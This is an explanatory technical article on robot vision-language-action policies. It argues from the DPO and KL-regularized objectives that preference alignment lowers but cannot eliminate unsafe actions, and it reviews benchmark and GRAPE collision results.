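# Preference alignment and formal safety guarantees in robot foundation policies

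## What does a robot foundation policy do, and when is an action admissible?

A robot foundation policy is a large neural network that maps a robot's sensor readings and an instruction in ordinary language to the robot's movements. Developers train it on data from many tasks, and often from many different robots, so that one network can both fold laundry and load a dishwasher. The most common kind is the vision-language-action (VLA) model, which developers build on a vision-language model, a network that can already answer questions about pictures. *π0.7* (2026), by Ai, Amin and colleagues, describes a Physical Intelligence model of the same name that operates an espresso machine, peels vegetables and slices a zucchini. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 can control robots ranging from a tabletop arm to a full humanoid, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind unveils Gemini Robotics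 2 to power robots of all shapes*.

Robots like these handle blades and hot drinks near people, so developers also train them to behave safely. One method is preference alignment, which fine-tunes the policy on comparisons so that preferred behaviour becomes more likely than dispreferred behaviour. This makes unsafe actions rarer, but whether it can guarantee that a particular unsafe action will never happen depends on what the policy outputs and what makes an output unsafe.

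### From camera image to movement

Nearly all VLA models have the same three parts, described in *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026). A visual encoder cuts each camera image into patches and turns every patch into a list of numbers. A language backbone, the same type of network that runs a chatbot, processes those numbers alongside the words of the instruction and, in many systems, the positions of the robot's joints. An action decoder then converts the backbone's output into robot commands.

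The whole network amounts to a conditional probability distribution:

$$\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_{\le t},\, l)$$

This is the probability of action $a_t$ at time $t$, given the observations $o$ up to that time and the instruction $l$; $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. The policy uses a distribution because there is rarely only one right movement. For example, one person might reach around a cup from the left and another from the right, and the average of the two paths would knock the cup over. The robot executes one sample from the distribution, so the same observations and instruction can lead to different movements on different runs.

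Most of the training is imitation. People steer robots through tasks by remote control, and the training procedure adjusts $\theta$ to raise the probability of the actions they took. One public collection, Open X-Embodiment, holds about a million such demonstrations from 22 types of robot. An action scores well under this objective because a demonstrator took it, and whether it causes harm does not affect the score. The training data for π0.7 also deliberately includes failed episodes, with labels for quality and for mistakes. At run time the prompt specifies quality 5 out of 5 and no mistakes. This steers the policy away from the bad episodes, but the same weights were also trained to reproduce them.

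Once the robot is running, the policy works in a closed loop, repeatedly taking in new camera images and outputting actions. π0.7 takes in up to four camera views and outputs an action chunk, a sequence of 50 steps generated together. The robot executes the first 15 or 25 steps before a new chunk takes over, and a simple controller turns each step into motor effort. Most of the robots in the π0.7 experiments run at 50 steps a second, so a new chunk takes over every 0.3 or 0.5 seconds. An arm moving at half a metre per second travels 15 to 25 centimetres in that time. Computing a chunk also takes time (the training simulates delays of up to 240 milliseconds), so the last steps executed from a chunk can be based on a camera image more than half a second old. According to *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (2026), executing more steps from each chunk makes movement smoother but reactions slower.

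### Where a check could go

A candidate action is any action the policy could output at a given moment, before anything reaches the motors. The form of the output determines what a candidate looks like and therefore where software could inspect it.

Early VLA models represented actions as tokens, the units in which a language model reads and writes. Google's RT-2 encodes each action as a string of eight integers (*RT-2*, 2023): one to signal the end of the task, three to shift the gripper, three to rotate it and one to open or close it. Each movement dimension has 256 possible values, each with its own token. The open model OpenVLA uses seven such tokens per step, and its 256 values divide the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the movements in the training data (*OpenVLA*, 2024).

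This form allows the earliest check, because software can set the probability of forbidden tokens to zero before the policy chooses each token. In *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, a survey of safety in robot manipulation, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) suggest that a system could block or reweight unsafe tokens in the action vocabulary. But one token is rarely enough to tell whether an action is safe. A large sideways shift can be harmless or disastrous depending on the other six numbers in the action and on who is standing there, so a useful check needs the rest of the action, or a prediction of it.

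Token-by-token output is also slow. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) reports that OpenVLA needs 0.33 seconds for a single step on a data-centre graphics chip, so a 50-step chunk would take more than 16 seconds. *Vision-Language Models Are Joint Denoisers in Robotic Action Generation* (2026) traces a shift towards generating continuous numbers through diffusion or flow matching, which most recent models now use. Both methods start from random noise and refine it into a complete chunk over several passes; π0.7 uses five. These methods have no vocabulary to prune, and the partly refined numbers are not yet a movement the robot would execute, so the natural place for a check is the finished chunk. Software can discard an unacceptable chunk and generate another, or shift it to the nearest acceptable one.

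An action chunk that was admissible when the policy produced it may no longer be admissible 0.4 seconds later, because the person has moved. This is a reason to check each command again before it reaches the motors. *Physical AI* (2026) lists the requirements for such a check as sufficiently fresh estimates of the robot's state, a decision before the control deadline, and a feasible alternative to replace a rejected command.

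Some systems output calls to named skills instead of movements. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics ER 2 is a planning model that takes in video and selects the robot's next step. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, explain that developers declare VLA models, navigation software and other functions as tools, which the planner calls. In one demonstration, it has Boston Dynamics' robot Spot fetch a snack by calling the robot's movement functions. A call is the easiest kind of candidate to inspect because it is a readable line with a name and arguments. A program can refuse "hand over the knife" before anything moves. But the check covers only the call, so if the skill is a VLA model that generates its own tokens or chunks, an approved call can still result in a bad movement.

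### The knife on the counter

Before any of these checks can run, someone has to specify what counts as unsafe. A specification is an explicit, checkable statement of what the robot must never do or must always maintain. Some specifications are easy to write, such as limits on joint angles, but others are hard. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, cite the rule that a soft toy must not go on a hot stove, which no limit on force or distance captures.

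Wu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Embodiment Meets Environment*, show what a checkable version looks like for caregiving robots. A rule such as "keep the gripper 30 centimetres away from a person" becomes a function of the state $x$, meaning the positions of robot, person and objects:

$$h(x) = \text{dist}(\text{robot}, \text{human}) - d_{\min}$$

The rule holds whenever $h(x) \ge 0$, and all the states where it holds make up the safe set. Measuring distance alone is sometimes not enough. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a robot holds a knife, and the danger depends on both whether a person is nearby and which way the blade points. Their system can therefore also impose rules about orientation.

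A robot's next action is not admissible just because the robot is in the safe set now. Suppose a robot arm is carrying a knife along a counter past a seated person, and the specification requires at least 30 centimetres between the blade and the person. The blade is 50 centimetres away and closing at one metre per second. The arm's best evasive move is to brake, and it travels 10 centimetres before it stops. The person may lean in by up to 10 centimetres at any time.

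One candidate action holds the speed for another tenth of a second. When it ends, the gap is 40 centimetres, or 30 if the person has already leaned in, so the robot has broken no rule. But the arm still needs 10 centimetres to stop, so the blade can finish 20 centimetres from the person whatever the policy proposes next. Holding the speed made that later violation unavoidable. Braking immediately would have stopped the blade 40 centimetres away, leaving 30 even if the person leaned in fully.

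Holding the speed is therefore inadmissible, and braking is admissible. An admissible action keeps the robot in a region where some available action can always preserve the specification, whatever disturbance the model allows (here, the lean). Control theorists call this region a controlled invariant set. It is usually smaller than the safe set because it excludes states that satisfy the specification now but from which no sequence of actions can guarantee that it stays satisfied. Usage varies, and *ShieldVLA* (2026), for example, calls the smaller region the "safe set". According to *Human-AI Safety* (2024), the fundamental problem of safety-critical control is that actions that seem to violate nothing can lead to states from which catastrophe is inevitable.

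Admissibility therefore depends on the robot's surroundings as well as the motor command. The same ten-centimetre swing is admissible in an empty kitchen but not beside the seated person. Admissibility also depends on assumptions about how the robot brakes and how people move, which a formal definition must state. For example, if the person can lean in by 20 centimetres, even immediate braking is too late.

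### Unlikely and impossible

Suppose a policy has a one-in-a-million chance of selecting an inadmissible action at each decision. A robot that decides every 0.3 seconds makes 96,000 decisions in an eight-hour day, so a hundred such robots would execute about ten inadmissible actions a day. Better training might cut that to one a day, or one a year, which would be a worthwhile improvement. If the system cannot execute inadmissible actions at all, the number stays at zero regardless of how many robots run or for how long.

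Existing policies already make some outputs impossible. When RT-2 receives a robot task, its decoder samples only from valid action tokens, so the model cannot output a word where the robot needs a number. OpenVLA's value range rules out any single movement larger than nearly all of those in its training data. Both restrictions hold by construction, but neither depends on whether a movement is dangerous, so every permitted value stays available even when a hand is in the way.

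Kim and colleagues write in their June 2026 survey that preference alignment can bias a policy away from unsafe behaviour, but that it "does not exclude unsafe candidates by construction or provide formal assurance". The survey sorts safety methods by whether they act on the plan, on the policy's choice of action, or during execution, and it places preference alignment in the second group. It still credits preference training with significant reductions in collision rates.

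Kim and colleagues assert the limit and do not derive it, though the framework of their chapter makes the reason fairly plain. They treat the making of a policy as a constrained optimisation problem:

$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi} J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C_i(\pi) \le 0, \quad i = 1, \dots, m$$

$J$ scores how good a policy $\pi$ is, $\Pi$ is the set of available policies, and each $C_i$ is an explicit constraint. Preference alignment changes $J$ without adding any $C_i$, so a policy that sometimes swings the knife too close scores worse but can still be selected. Adding a constraint doesn't by itself prevent this either. As the survey notes, many constrained training methods limit only expected harm, which still permits violations in particular states.

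### What a safety claim can rest on

Kim and colleagues also sort safety claims by the evidence behind them, and classify each paper by the strongest claim its analysis supports.

Formal evidence is a deterministic conclusion derived from explicit assumptions by a theorem, a certificate or a logical check. For the knife, it might be a proof that the blade never comes within 30 centimetres of the person if the arm stops within 10 centimetres and the person leans in by no more than 10. The proof covers every case that meets those assumptions, including untested ones. If the person stands up and walks towards the arm, it no longer applies. The survey describes an inevitable "abstraction gap" between the model in any proof and the real world.

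Statistical evidence bounds how probable a failure is. If the arm passes people 3,000 times without a violation, and the trials are independent draws from the conditions of actual use, then the violation rate is below one in a thousand with 95% confidence, which still allows some failures. This method needs no equations for how a person leans, but it depends on the sampling assumption, so a bound from laboratory kitchens does not apply to a house with toddlers.

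Empirical evidence consists of test results, such as fewer collisions on a benchmark or lower contact forces in a simulator. Tests can cover the complete system, which proofs seldom do. But they provide no bound beyond the cases tried, and rare hazards are the ones a test set is most likely to miss. The survey rates the evidence for preference alignment, and for reward shaping in general, as empirical.

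What safety evidence can show depends on what was tested or proved, as well as on how rigorously. A planner may prove that "pick up the knife, carry it to the sink, put it down" is a valid order of steps without establishing how close the blade passes to anyone on the way. Kim and colleagues therefore do not accept evidence about a plan as evidence about a movement or a contact. They apply a similar rule to robustness. If a policy still finds the sink in poor light, they count that as a capability, and as safety evidence only if the test also tied the poor light to a hazard, for instance by measuring how near the blade came to a person.

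## Why does preference training leave unsafe actions possible?

The usual training objective in preference alignment rewards good actions but also penalises the policy for differing from the starting policy. Even the best possible policy under that objective keeps some probability on every action the starting policy could take, including the unsafe ones. Most of the theory comes from work on language models, where an "action" is a piece of text, but the same algebra applies to robots.

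### What the objective rewards

Let $s$ stand for everything the policy receives at a decision (the observations and the instruction) and $a$ for a candidate action. A reward function $r(s,a)$ scores the action. The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the policy before alignment, usually the product of imitation. Training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, r(s,a) \;-\; \beta \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}$$

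The first sum is the expected reward. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they differ more. The positive number $\beta$ controls how strongly this difference is penalized. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty keeps the policy near the outputs on which the reward is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

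*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) solves this problem with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, which enforces the rule that probabilities add up to one. At the optimum, the derivative with respect to each $\pi(a \mid s)$ is zero:

$$r(s,a) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} - \beta - \lambda = 0$$

Solving for $\pi$ gives $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ times $\exp(r/\beta)$ times a factor that is the same for every action. That factor only makes the probabilities add up to one, so

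$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, \exp\!\big(r(s,a)/\beta\big)}{Z(s)}, \qquad Z(s) = \sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, \exp\!\big(r(s,a)/\beta\big)$$

The exponential of a finite number is never zero, so an action has positive probability under $\pi^*$ exactly when it has positive probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. This kind of training therefore leaves the policy's support, the set of actions with non-zero probability, unchanged. (For continuous actions, the sums become integrals, and the argument holds as long as $Z$ is finite, which an upper limit on the reward ensures.) The same rule applies to useful actions. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, an output that the reference policy never produces cannot gain any probability.

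The KL term prevents training from removing an unsafe action completely. As $\pi(a \mid s)$ approaches zero, the term $-\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ in the objective's derivative grows without limit and eventually outweighs any finite penalty in $r$, so the objective is higher when the action has a tiny probability than when it has none.

Suppose the arm is carrying its knife past the seated person, and the reference policy gives probability 0.02 to an unsafe action, such as holding its speed, and 0.98 to safe ones. The unsafe action's reward is 2 below that of the safe actions, and $\beta$ is 0.5. Alignment multiplies the unsafe action's weight by $e^{-2/0.5} = e^{-4} \approx 0.0183$ relative to the others:

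$$\pi^*(\text{unsafe}) = \frac{0.02 \times 0.0183}{0.98 + 0.02 \times 0.0183} \approx 0.00037$$

The unsafe action is now more than fifty times rarer. But a robot that decides every 0.3 seconds makes 1,000 decisions in five minutes. If each one carries this risk independently, the chance of at least one unsafe action is

$$1 - (1 - 0.00037)^{1000} \approx 0.31$$

The reference policy would have averaged 20 unsafe actions in the same five minutes, so 31% is a large improvement. Treating decisions as independent is a simplification, since consecutive decisions involve nearly the same scene. A real arm also spends only part of its time near people. A harsher penalty helps too, because with this $\beta$ every extra 1.15 points of reward gap makes the unsafe action about ten times rarer, but no finite gap reduces its probability to zero.

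Setting $\beta$ to zero would remove the penalty. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the optimal policy then puts all its probability on the output with the highest reward. An unsafe action would have zero probability in any state where a safe one scored higher. But the reward is usually a learned model, and Korbak and colleagues note that policies trained against such models can exploit their errors. Without the penalty, safety depends entirely on a safe action having the highest reward in every state.

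### From comparisons to a loss

In preference alignment, the reward comes from people or software comparing pairs of actions. The usual link between the two is the Bradley-Terry model, which turns a difference in reward into the probability that one action wins the comparison:

$$P(a_w \succ a_l \mid s) = \sigma\big(r(s,a_w) - r(s,a_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

$a_w$ is the preferred action and $a_l$ the dispreferred one. The gap of 2 in the knife example means annotators choose the safe action in 88% of comparisons. Reducing the unsafe action's probability to one in a million would require a gap of about 5, which means annotators would choose the safe action in 99.3% of comparisons.

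The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first fits a reward model to the comparisons and then trains the policy against it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, skips the reward model. They rearrange the formula for the optimum so that it expresses the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(s,a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} + \beta \log Z(s)$$

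Substituting this into the Bradley-Terry model removes $Z(s)$, because both actions belong to the same state and the term cancels. The policy can then learn from the comparisons directly, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_w \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_w \mid s)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_l \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_l \mid s)}\right)\right]$$

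Each training step raises the probability of the preferred action relative to the dispreferred one. The step gets smaller as the policy's implied reward for the preferred action rises relative to that for the dispreferred one. When the preferred action's implied reward is higher by 2, the weight on that pair is 0.12, and when it is higher by 5, the weight is below 0.01. Training therefore does less to suppress an unsafe action as the action becomes rarer.

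For robots, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *GRAPE*, extend this loss from single actions to trajectories, meaning complete runs of a task. The probability that a policy produces the actions in a run $\zeta$ is the product of its probabilities at each step, so the logarithm is a sum:

$$\log \frac{\pi_\theta(\zeta)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\zeta)} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

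$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(\zeta_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\zeta_w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(\zeta_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\zeta_l)}\right)\right]$$

GRAPE also produces the comparisons automatically. It runs the policy many times on each task, and a vision-language model splits every run into stages. A large language model writes a cost function $C_i$ for each stage, which can include a charge for collisions. The score of a run is

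$$R(\zeta) = \lambda_1 \log \pi(\zeta) + \lambda_2 \prod_i e^{-C_i} + \lambda_3 I_{\text{success}}$$

The three terms measure how likely the policy already was to produce the run, how low its costs were, and whether it completed the task ($I_{\text{success}}$ is 1 or 0). GRAPE pairs each of the $m$ best runs with each of the $m$ worst, trains on the resulting $m^2$ comparisons, and repeats with fresh runs.

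This makes collisions less frequent, but the score does not rule out any run as unacceptable. If costs are non-negative, the middle term lies between 0 and 1, so even the worst collision lowers the score by at most $\lambda_2$. With a large enough $\lambda_3$, a run that finishes the task and grazes someone's arm can outrank one that stops short and touches nobody. The first term also favours whatever the policy already tends to do, including dangerous actions.

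### What a comparison leaves out

The preference loss depends only on differences in reward. Rafailov and colleagues prove that lowering the reward of every action in a state by 100 points would change neither the predicted comparisons nor the optimal policy. Comparison data therefore cannot show that two options are both unacceptable. Suppose an annotator watches two clips of the arm passing the seated person, one with the blade 20 centimetres away and the other with it 10 centimetres away. The annotator prefers the 20-centimetre pass, so training favours it over the other, although the specification requires 30 centimetres.

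*Learning Safe Flow Matching Robot Policies from Binary Feasibility Oracles* (2026) uses absolute feasibility labels, which preference training lacks. Its feasibility oracle takes a single configuration of the arm's joints and returns 1 if the safety constraints allow it and 0 if they do not. An action chunk is feasible only if every configuration in it gets a 1. Its feasibility does not depend on how a policy ranks it against other chunks.

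Preferences can also conflict with safety. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) notes that people may prefer some unsafe stretches of behaviour and reject some safe ones. For instance, an annotator might prefer the faster of two deliveries without noticing how close the blade came. The method therefore uses separate safety labels and limits the cumulative cost of unsafe behaviour, as in constrained reinforcement learning.

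Labels on whole trajectories are even less precise. Suppose a run has 200 steps and the blade comes too close in three of them. If the run loses its comparison, the gradient of GRAPE's loss pushes down the log-probabilities of all 200 actions with equal weight, including the harmless ones. If it wins because the robot dropped the knife in the other run, training pushes up all 200, including the dangerous ones. Over many comparisons, harmless actions should appear in both winning and losing runs, so the effects on them roughly cancel out and leave a net push against the dangerous ones. This is probably how collision rates fall. But the averaging needs many examples, and the training data contains few examples of rare hazards.

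Some situations do not appear in the preference data. According to *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), a policy can be optimal for the DPO loss if it matches the ideal policy on the preference data, whatever it does elsewhere. The knife calculation assumed that the unsafe action's reward was 2 lower. If no comparison included a toddler on the kitchen floor, the data does not determine how large that gap is when one is there, or even which action has the higher reward. The same weights control the robot around seated adults and around toddlers, so training around seated adults may well make it more careful around toddlers too. That depends on how the network generalises, which the loss does not measure.

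### What the network can output

The formula for $\pi^*$ gives the optimum, which a real network only approximates. The network could assign zero probability to an action that has positive probability under $\pi^*$, but the usual designs make this unlikely.

A policy that outputs tokens scores each possible token and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash* that finite scores always give every token positive probability, unless software masks some of them. OpenVLA represents an action as seven tokens with 256 possible values each, which allows about 72 quadrillion different actions. All of them have positive probability in every state, before and after alignment.

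A positive probability can still be negligible. The same team compared language models before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. On problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, one base model solved 93.3% of the problems at least once in 8,192 attempts at each. After training it solved only 83.3%, although it had become more reliable on a single attempt in many other tests. Training had made some correct solutions so rare that thousands of attempts missed them. Preference alignment might make an unsafe action just as rare, which would be useful. But the chance of seeing an output of probability $p$ in $n$ independent samples is $1-(1-p)^n$, so a test with $n$ samples will usually miss anything much rarer than one in $n$. The robot with the knife makes 8,192 decisions in 41 minutes, so an unsafe action too rare to appear in a test of that size could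 still occur over longer use.

Flow-matching policies have no softmax over actions. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) describes a typical policy that starts with Gaussian noise and refines it in about ten steps, each adding a small multiple of a learned velocity $v_\theta(A, o)$ to the current action chunk $A$. Gaussian noise has positive density everywhere, so the starting chunk can fall in any region of possible values. Whether the final chunk can too depends on how the steps transform the noise.

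Suppose the whole transformation is smooth and invertible, with a smooth inverse $\varphi$ that leads from every conceivable chunk $a$ back to the noise that produces it. *Expressivity of Bi-Lipschitz Normalizing Flows* (2026) gives the density of the output in this case:

$$p(a) = p_Z\big(\varphi(a)\big)\,\big|\det J_\varphi(a)\big|$$

The first factor is the Gaussian density of the noise, which is always positive. The second measures how much the inverse locally stretches or squeezes volume, and it cannot be zero because the transformation is smooth and invertible. Every chunk therefore has positive density, and every unsafe region with any volume has positive probability. Preference alignment changes $v_\theta$ and therefore these probabilities, but it cannot make any of them zero while the transformation stays smooth and invertible.

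The condition does not always hold. Each step is certain to be invertible if the step size times the Lipschitz constant of $v_\theta$ (the fastest rate at which the velocity changes as the chunk changes) is below one. With ten equal steps, this guarantee requires a constant below ten. Ordinary training does not enforce this limit, so a real policy may map different noise samples to the same chunk. Software that clips commands to the joint limits also removes all density beyond them. The resulting policy may therefore have regions of zero density, but nothing makes those regions match the unsafe ones.

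Smooth invertible maps also put some probability on unsafe paths when all the training data are safe. In the earlier example, people reach around a cup from the left or the right, so the demonstrations form two separate groups of paths with a gap between them. The noise forms a single cloud, which a continuous invertible map cannot split in two. *Relaxing Bijectivity Constraints with Continuously Indexed Normalising Flows* (2019) proves that such a map can only approximate the two groups, and that a closer approximation needs ever more extreme stretching or squeezing. As a result, some density leaks into the gap, which *Variations and Relaxations of Normalizing Flows* (2023) calls "smearing". For the robot, the gap contains the paths that hit the cup.

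### Can training drive a rejected action to zero?

The support argument assumes finite rewards, but the ideal rewards are infinite when annotators always prefer one action to another. In that case, the Bradley-Terry model requires $\sigma(\text{gap}) = 1$, which no finite reward gap achieves. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) show in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that the optimal policy then gives the rejected action a probability of exactly zero, however strong the KL penalty.

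Preferences in real data often look unanimous because each pair tends to get only one label or a few. If 80% of people would prefer braking, three independent annotators will all choose it 51% of the time, which makes the preference look certain. The ideal DPO solution for such data can therefore exclude an action.

In practice, training stops before the scores become infinite, and a softmax over finite scores never gives an action zero probability. Methods that fit a separate reward model stay further from zero because the fitted rewards remain finite. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues regard a zero probability as a fault because it reflects a shortage of labels more than anything about the action. Their alternative, identity preference optimisation, replaces the unbounded quantity in the objective with the preference probability, which cannot exceed one. The optimal policy then stays close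 to the reference policy even when the labels are unanimous, so the rejected action keeps some probability.

Even if training gave rejected actions a probability of exactly zero, this would cover only the actions that someone compared. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) analyses a dataset in which every response appears in just one pair. The DPO loss reaches its minimum when all the rejected responses have zero probability and the preferred ones have any probability above zero. Nearly all the probability can then go to responses that aren't in the data. Changing $\beta$ affects only how fast training approaches such a solution. A million rejected actions would be a tiny fraction of OpenVLA's 72 quadrillion possible actions. In a continuous action space, shifting a rejected swing by a millimetre produces a different action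 that nobody compared.

Preference training may also shift probability from a rejected action to a worse one. Suppose a policy brakes with probability 0.6, holds its speed with probability 0.3 and swerves with probability 0.1. Developers then train it on a single comparison, which prefers braking to holding speed. Braking falls to 0.2, holding speed falls to 0.01 and swerving rises to 0.79. The loss has fallen because braking is now 20 times as likely as holding speed, up from twice as likely. But the robot now usually swerves, an action no annotator has judged.

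*C2-DPO* (2025) shows that the DPO loss fixes only one relation between the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses, so both can fall towards zero together. Experiments in *Rethinking DPO* (2025) confirm that when both fall, probability moves towards responses outside the data. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for the fall in the preferred response's probability, and find that it can make training have the opposite of its intended effect. When they trained the small language model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" on a single prompt, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, while the probability of "Yes" rose. When they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%.

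In experiments on language models, Razin and colleagues find that displacement is strongest when the network represents the two responses similarly, and that removing the most similar pairs from the data largely prevents the damage. Robot data could have the same problem, since two attempts at one task may differ by only a few centimetres, but this is a conjecture. Because displacement is avoidable, it is a weaker objection to preference alignment than the support argument, which applies even when training works perfectly.

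### Taking only the top-ranked action

A robot could avoid the danger that comes from sampling by always executing the most probable action, a method called greedy decoding. This works in the knife example, where the unsafe action has probability 0.00037, so the robot never chooses it as long as at least one safe action is more likely. Truncated sampling, which discards the least likely tokens before drawing one, removes much of this risk too.

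However, both methods select actions by probability, and the most probable action may be unsafe. Suppose demonstrators always carried the knife along one stretch of counter at full speed because nobody was ever sitting there. Now someone is sitting there, half hidden behind a cupboard door. The reference policy assigns probability 0.99 to holding speed and 0.01 to braking. With the same reward gap of 2 and the same $\beta$, alignment reduces the unsafe action's probability to 0.64. Sampling would still choose it about two-thirds of the time, and greedy decoding would choose it every time. Under these settings, any unsafe action that starts above about 98% against a single safe alternative remains the most probable after alignment.

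Greedy decoding makes the behaviour repeatable, which helps engineers reproduce and correct failures. A flow policy is also repeatable if it always starts from the same noise. But the camera image is never quite the same twice, so a repeatable policy can still do something new in a different kitchen.

### What an outright ban requires

The formula for the optimum does allow exclusion if the reward of an unsafe action is minus infinity, because $\exp(-\infty)$ is zero. Korbak and colleagues discuss the equivalent case of a dialogue system that must never produce a curse word. Let $b(s,a)$ be 1 for permitted actions and 0 for forbidden ones. The target policy is then

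$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, b(s,a)}{Z(s)}$$

Forbidden actions have probability zero, and permitted ones keep their original proportions. (If the reference policy offers no permitted action at all, $Z$ is zero and the formula gives no answer, so the robot needs some other way to act.)

Training alone cannot reach this target with an ordinary softmax, because a softmax with finite scores gives every forbidden action some probability. Korbak and colleagues separate choosing a target distribution from approximating it, and warn that the network may be unable to represent the target. Under an infinite penalty, the softmax's expected reward is minus infinity whatever its weights are, so no adjustment improves the objective. A very large finite penalty avoids this problem but still leaves forbidden actions with a small positive probability.

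The exact zero must come from how the system generates or selects actions. The simplest method Korbak and colleagues mention is to discard an unacceptable sample and draw another. Masking forbidden tokens before sampling has a similar effect. Both methods need a $b(s,a)$ that software can evaluate for any candidate in any state. A list of words might be enough for the dialogue system. For the arm with the knife, $b$ must account for the blade's position and speed, the braking distance and how far the person might lean, and a set of comparisons between past runs does not define such a function.

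## How far does safety training reduce violations in experiments?

In experiments, safety training has cut robot foundation policies' violations by about 30% to 95%, but some violations remained in almost every test. The best theorems about this training bound quantities other than the number of violations a deployed robot commits.

### How often successful robots are unsafe

Developers usually judge a VLA model by how often it completes its task, which doesn't measure what the arm hit along the way. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu et al., 2026) added safety checks to two existing simulated test suites, LIBERO for tabletop tasks and RoboCasa-365 for kitchen tasks. The checks flag excessive contact, disturbed bystander objects, an unstable grip on a held object and contact between the robot's own parts. Fifteen tabletop policies completed more than 90% of their tasks on average, but 18% to 28% of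 their episodes were unsafe. In the kitchens, 38% to 56% of the successful runs failed at least one check. Some of these violations may be minor, since the checks count a nudged bowl as well as a hard collision.

Better demonstrations only partly reduce safety violations. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) describes a system that generates varied hazardous scenes, along with many collision-free demonstrations. Training on more varied data made policies safer, but a clear gap remained between completing tasks and strictly obeying the safety rules. The demonstrations are all safe, so a policy that imitates them never sees an example of what to avoid. Preference training provides such examples by pairing a worse run with a better one.

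### Preference training on robots

GRAPE, a 2024 method from Zhang and colleagues that ranks whole runs of a task, is an early example with results from a real arm. The team fine-tuned OpenVLA on demonstrations, had the resulting policy attempt 15 real tasks five times each, and selected 30 of those 75 runs as preference data. For the safety version, they lowered the threshold in the collision costs so that collisions weighed more in the ranking. They also made versions for efficiency and task completion.

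| Policy | Collisions, real robot | Success, real robot | Collisions, simulation | Success, simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 53.33% | 34.61% | 66.50% | 27.50% |
| GRAPE, safety | 29.84% | 54.31% | 46.00% | 37.00% |
| GRAPE, task completion | 38.60% | 58.46% | 59.50% | 42.50% |
| GRAPE, efficiency | 58.45% | 51.67% | 57.50% | 38.50% |

The safety version cut collisions by 44% on the real robot and 31% in simulation, and it also succeeded more often than the original policy. But the task-completion version, which had no special emphasis on safety, achieved about 15 of the 23 percentage points by which collisions fell on the real robot, probably because a more competent arm bumps into fewer things. The efficiency version collided more often on the real robot than the original policy did, so the benefit depends heavily on what the comparisons reward.

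Completing the task also seems to dominate GRAPE's ranking. Success adds 2 points to a run's score, while the term that contains the collision costs has a weight of 0.01. If costs are never negative, avoiding every collision adds at most 0.01 points, 1/200 of what finishing the task adds. Zhang and colleagues say they chose the weights so that the parts of the score contribute comparably, but that could only be true if some of the cost functions, which a language model writes, return negative values.

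Comparing whole runs also makes it hard to tell which steps affected safety. *SafeBranch* (Lee, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) addresses this for household planners, which choose steps such as "wipe the plate" and leave the movements to other software. When the planner breaks a safety rule in a simulator, a second model identifies the step responsible, and the simulator rewinds to it. The planner then receives a hint and proposes a safe alternative. *SafeBranch* removes the hint, pairs the unsafe and safe choices from the same situation, and trains the planner on these pairs with the standard DPO loss.

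In one task, the robot must put a peach from the fridge on a dirty plate, and the safety rule requires it to wipe the plate first and close the fridge. A planner trained on comparisons of whole runs skipped the wiping. A planner trained to imitate safe runs wiped the plate but then placed the peach over and over. The planner trained on paired steps completed the task safely.

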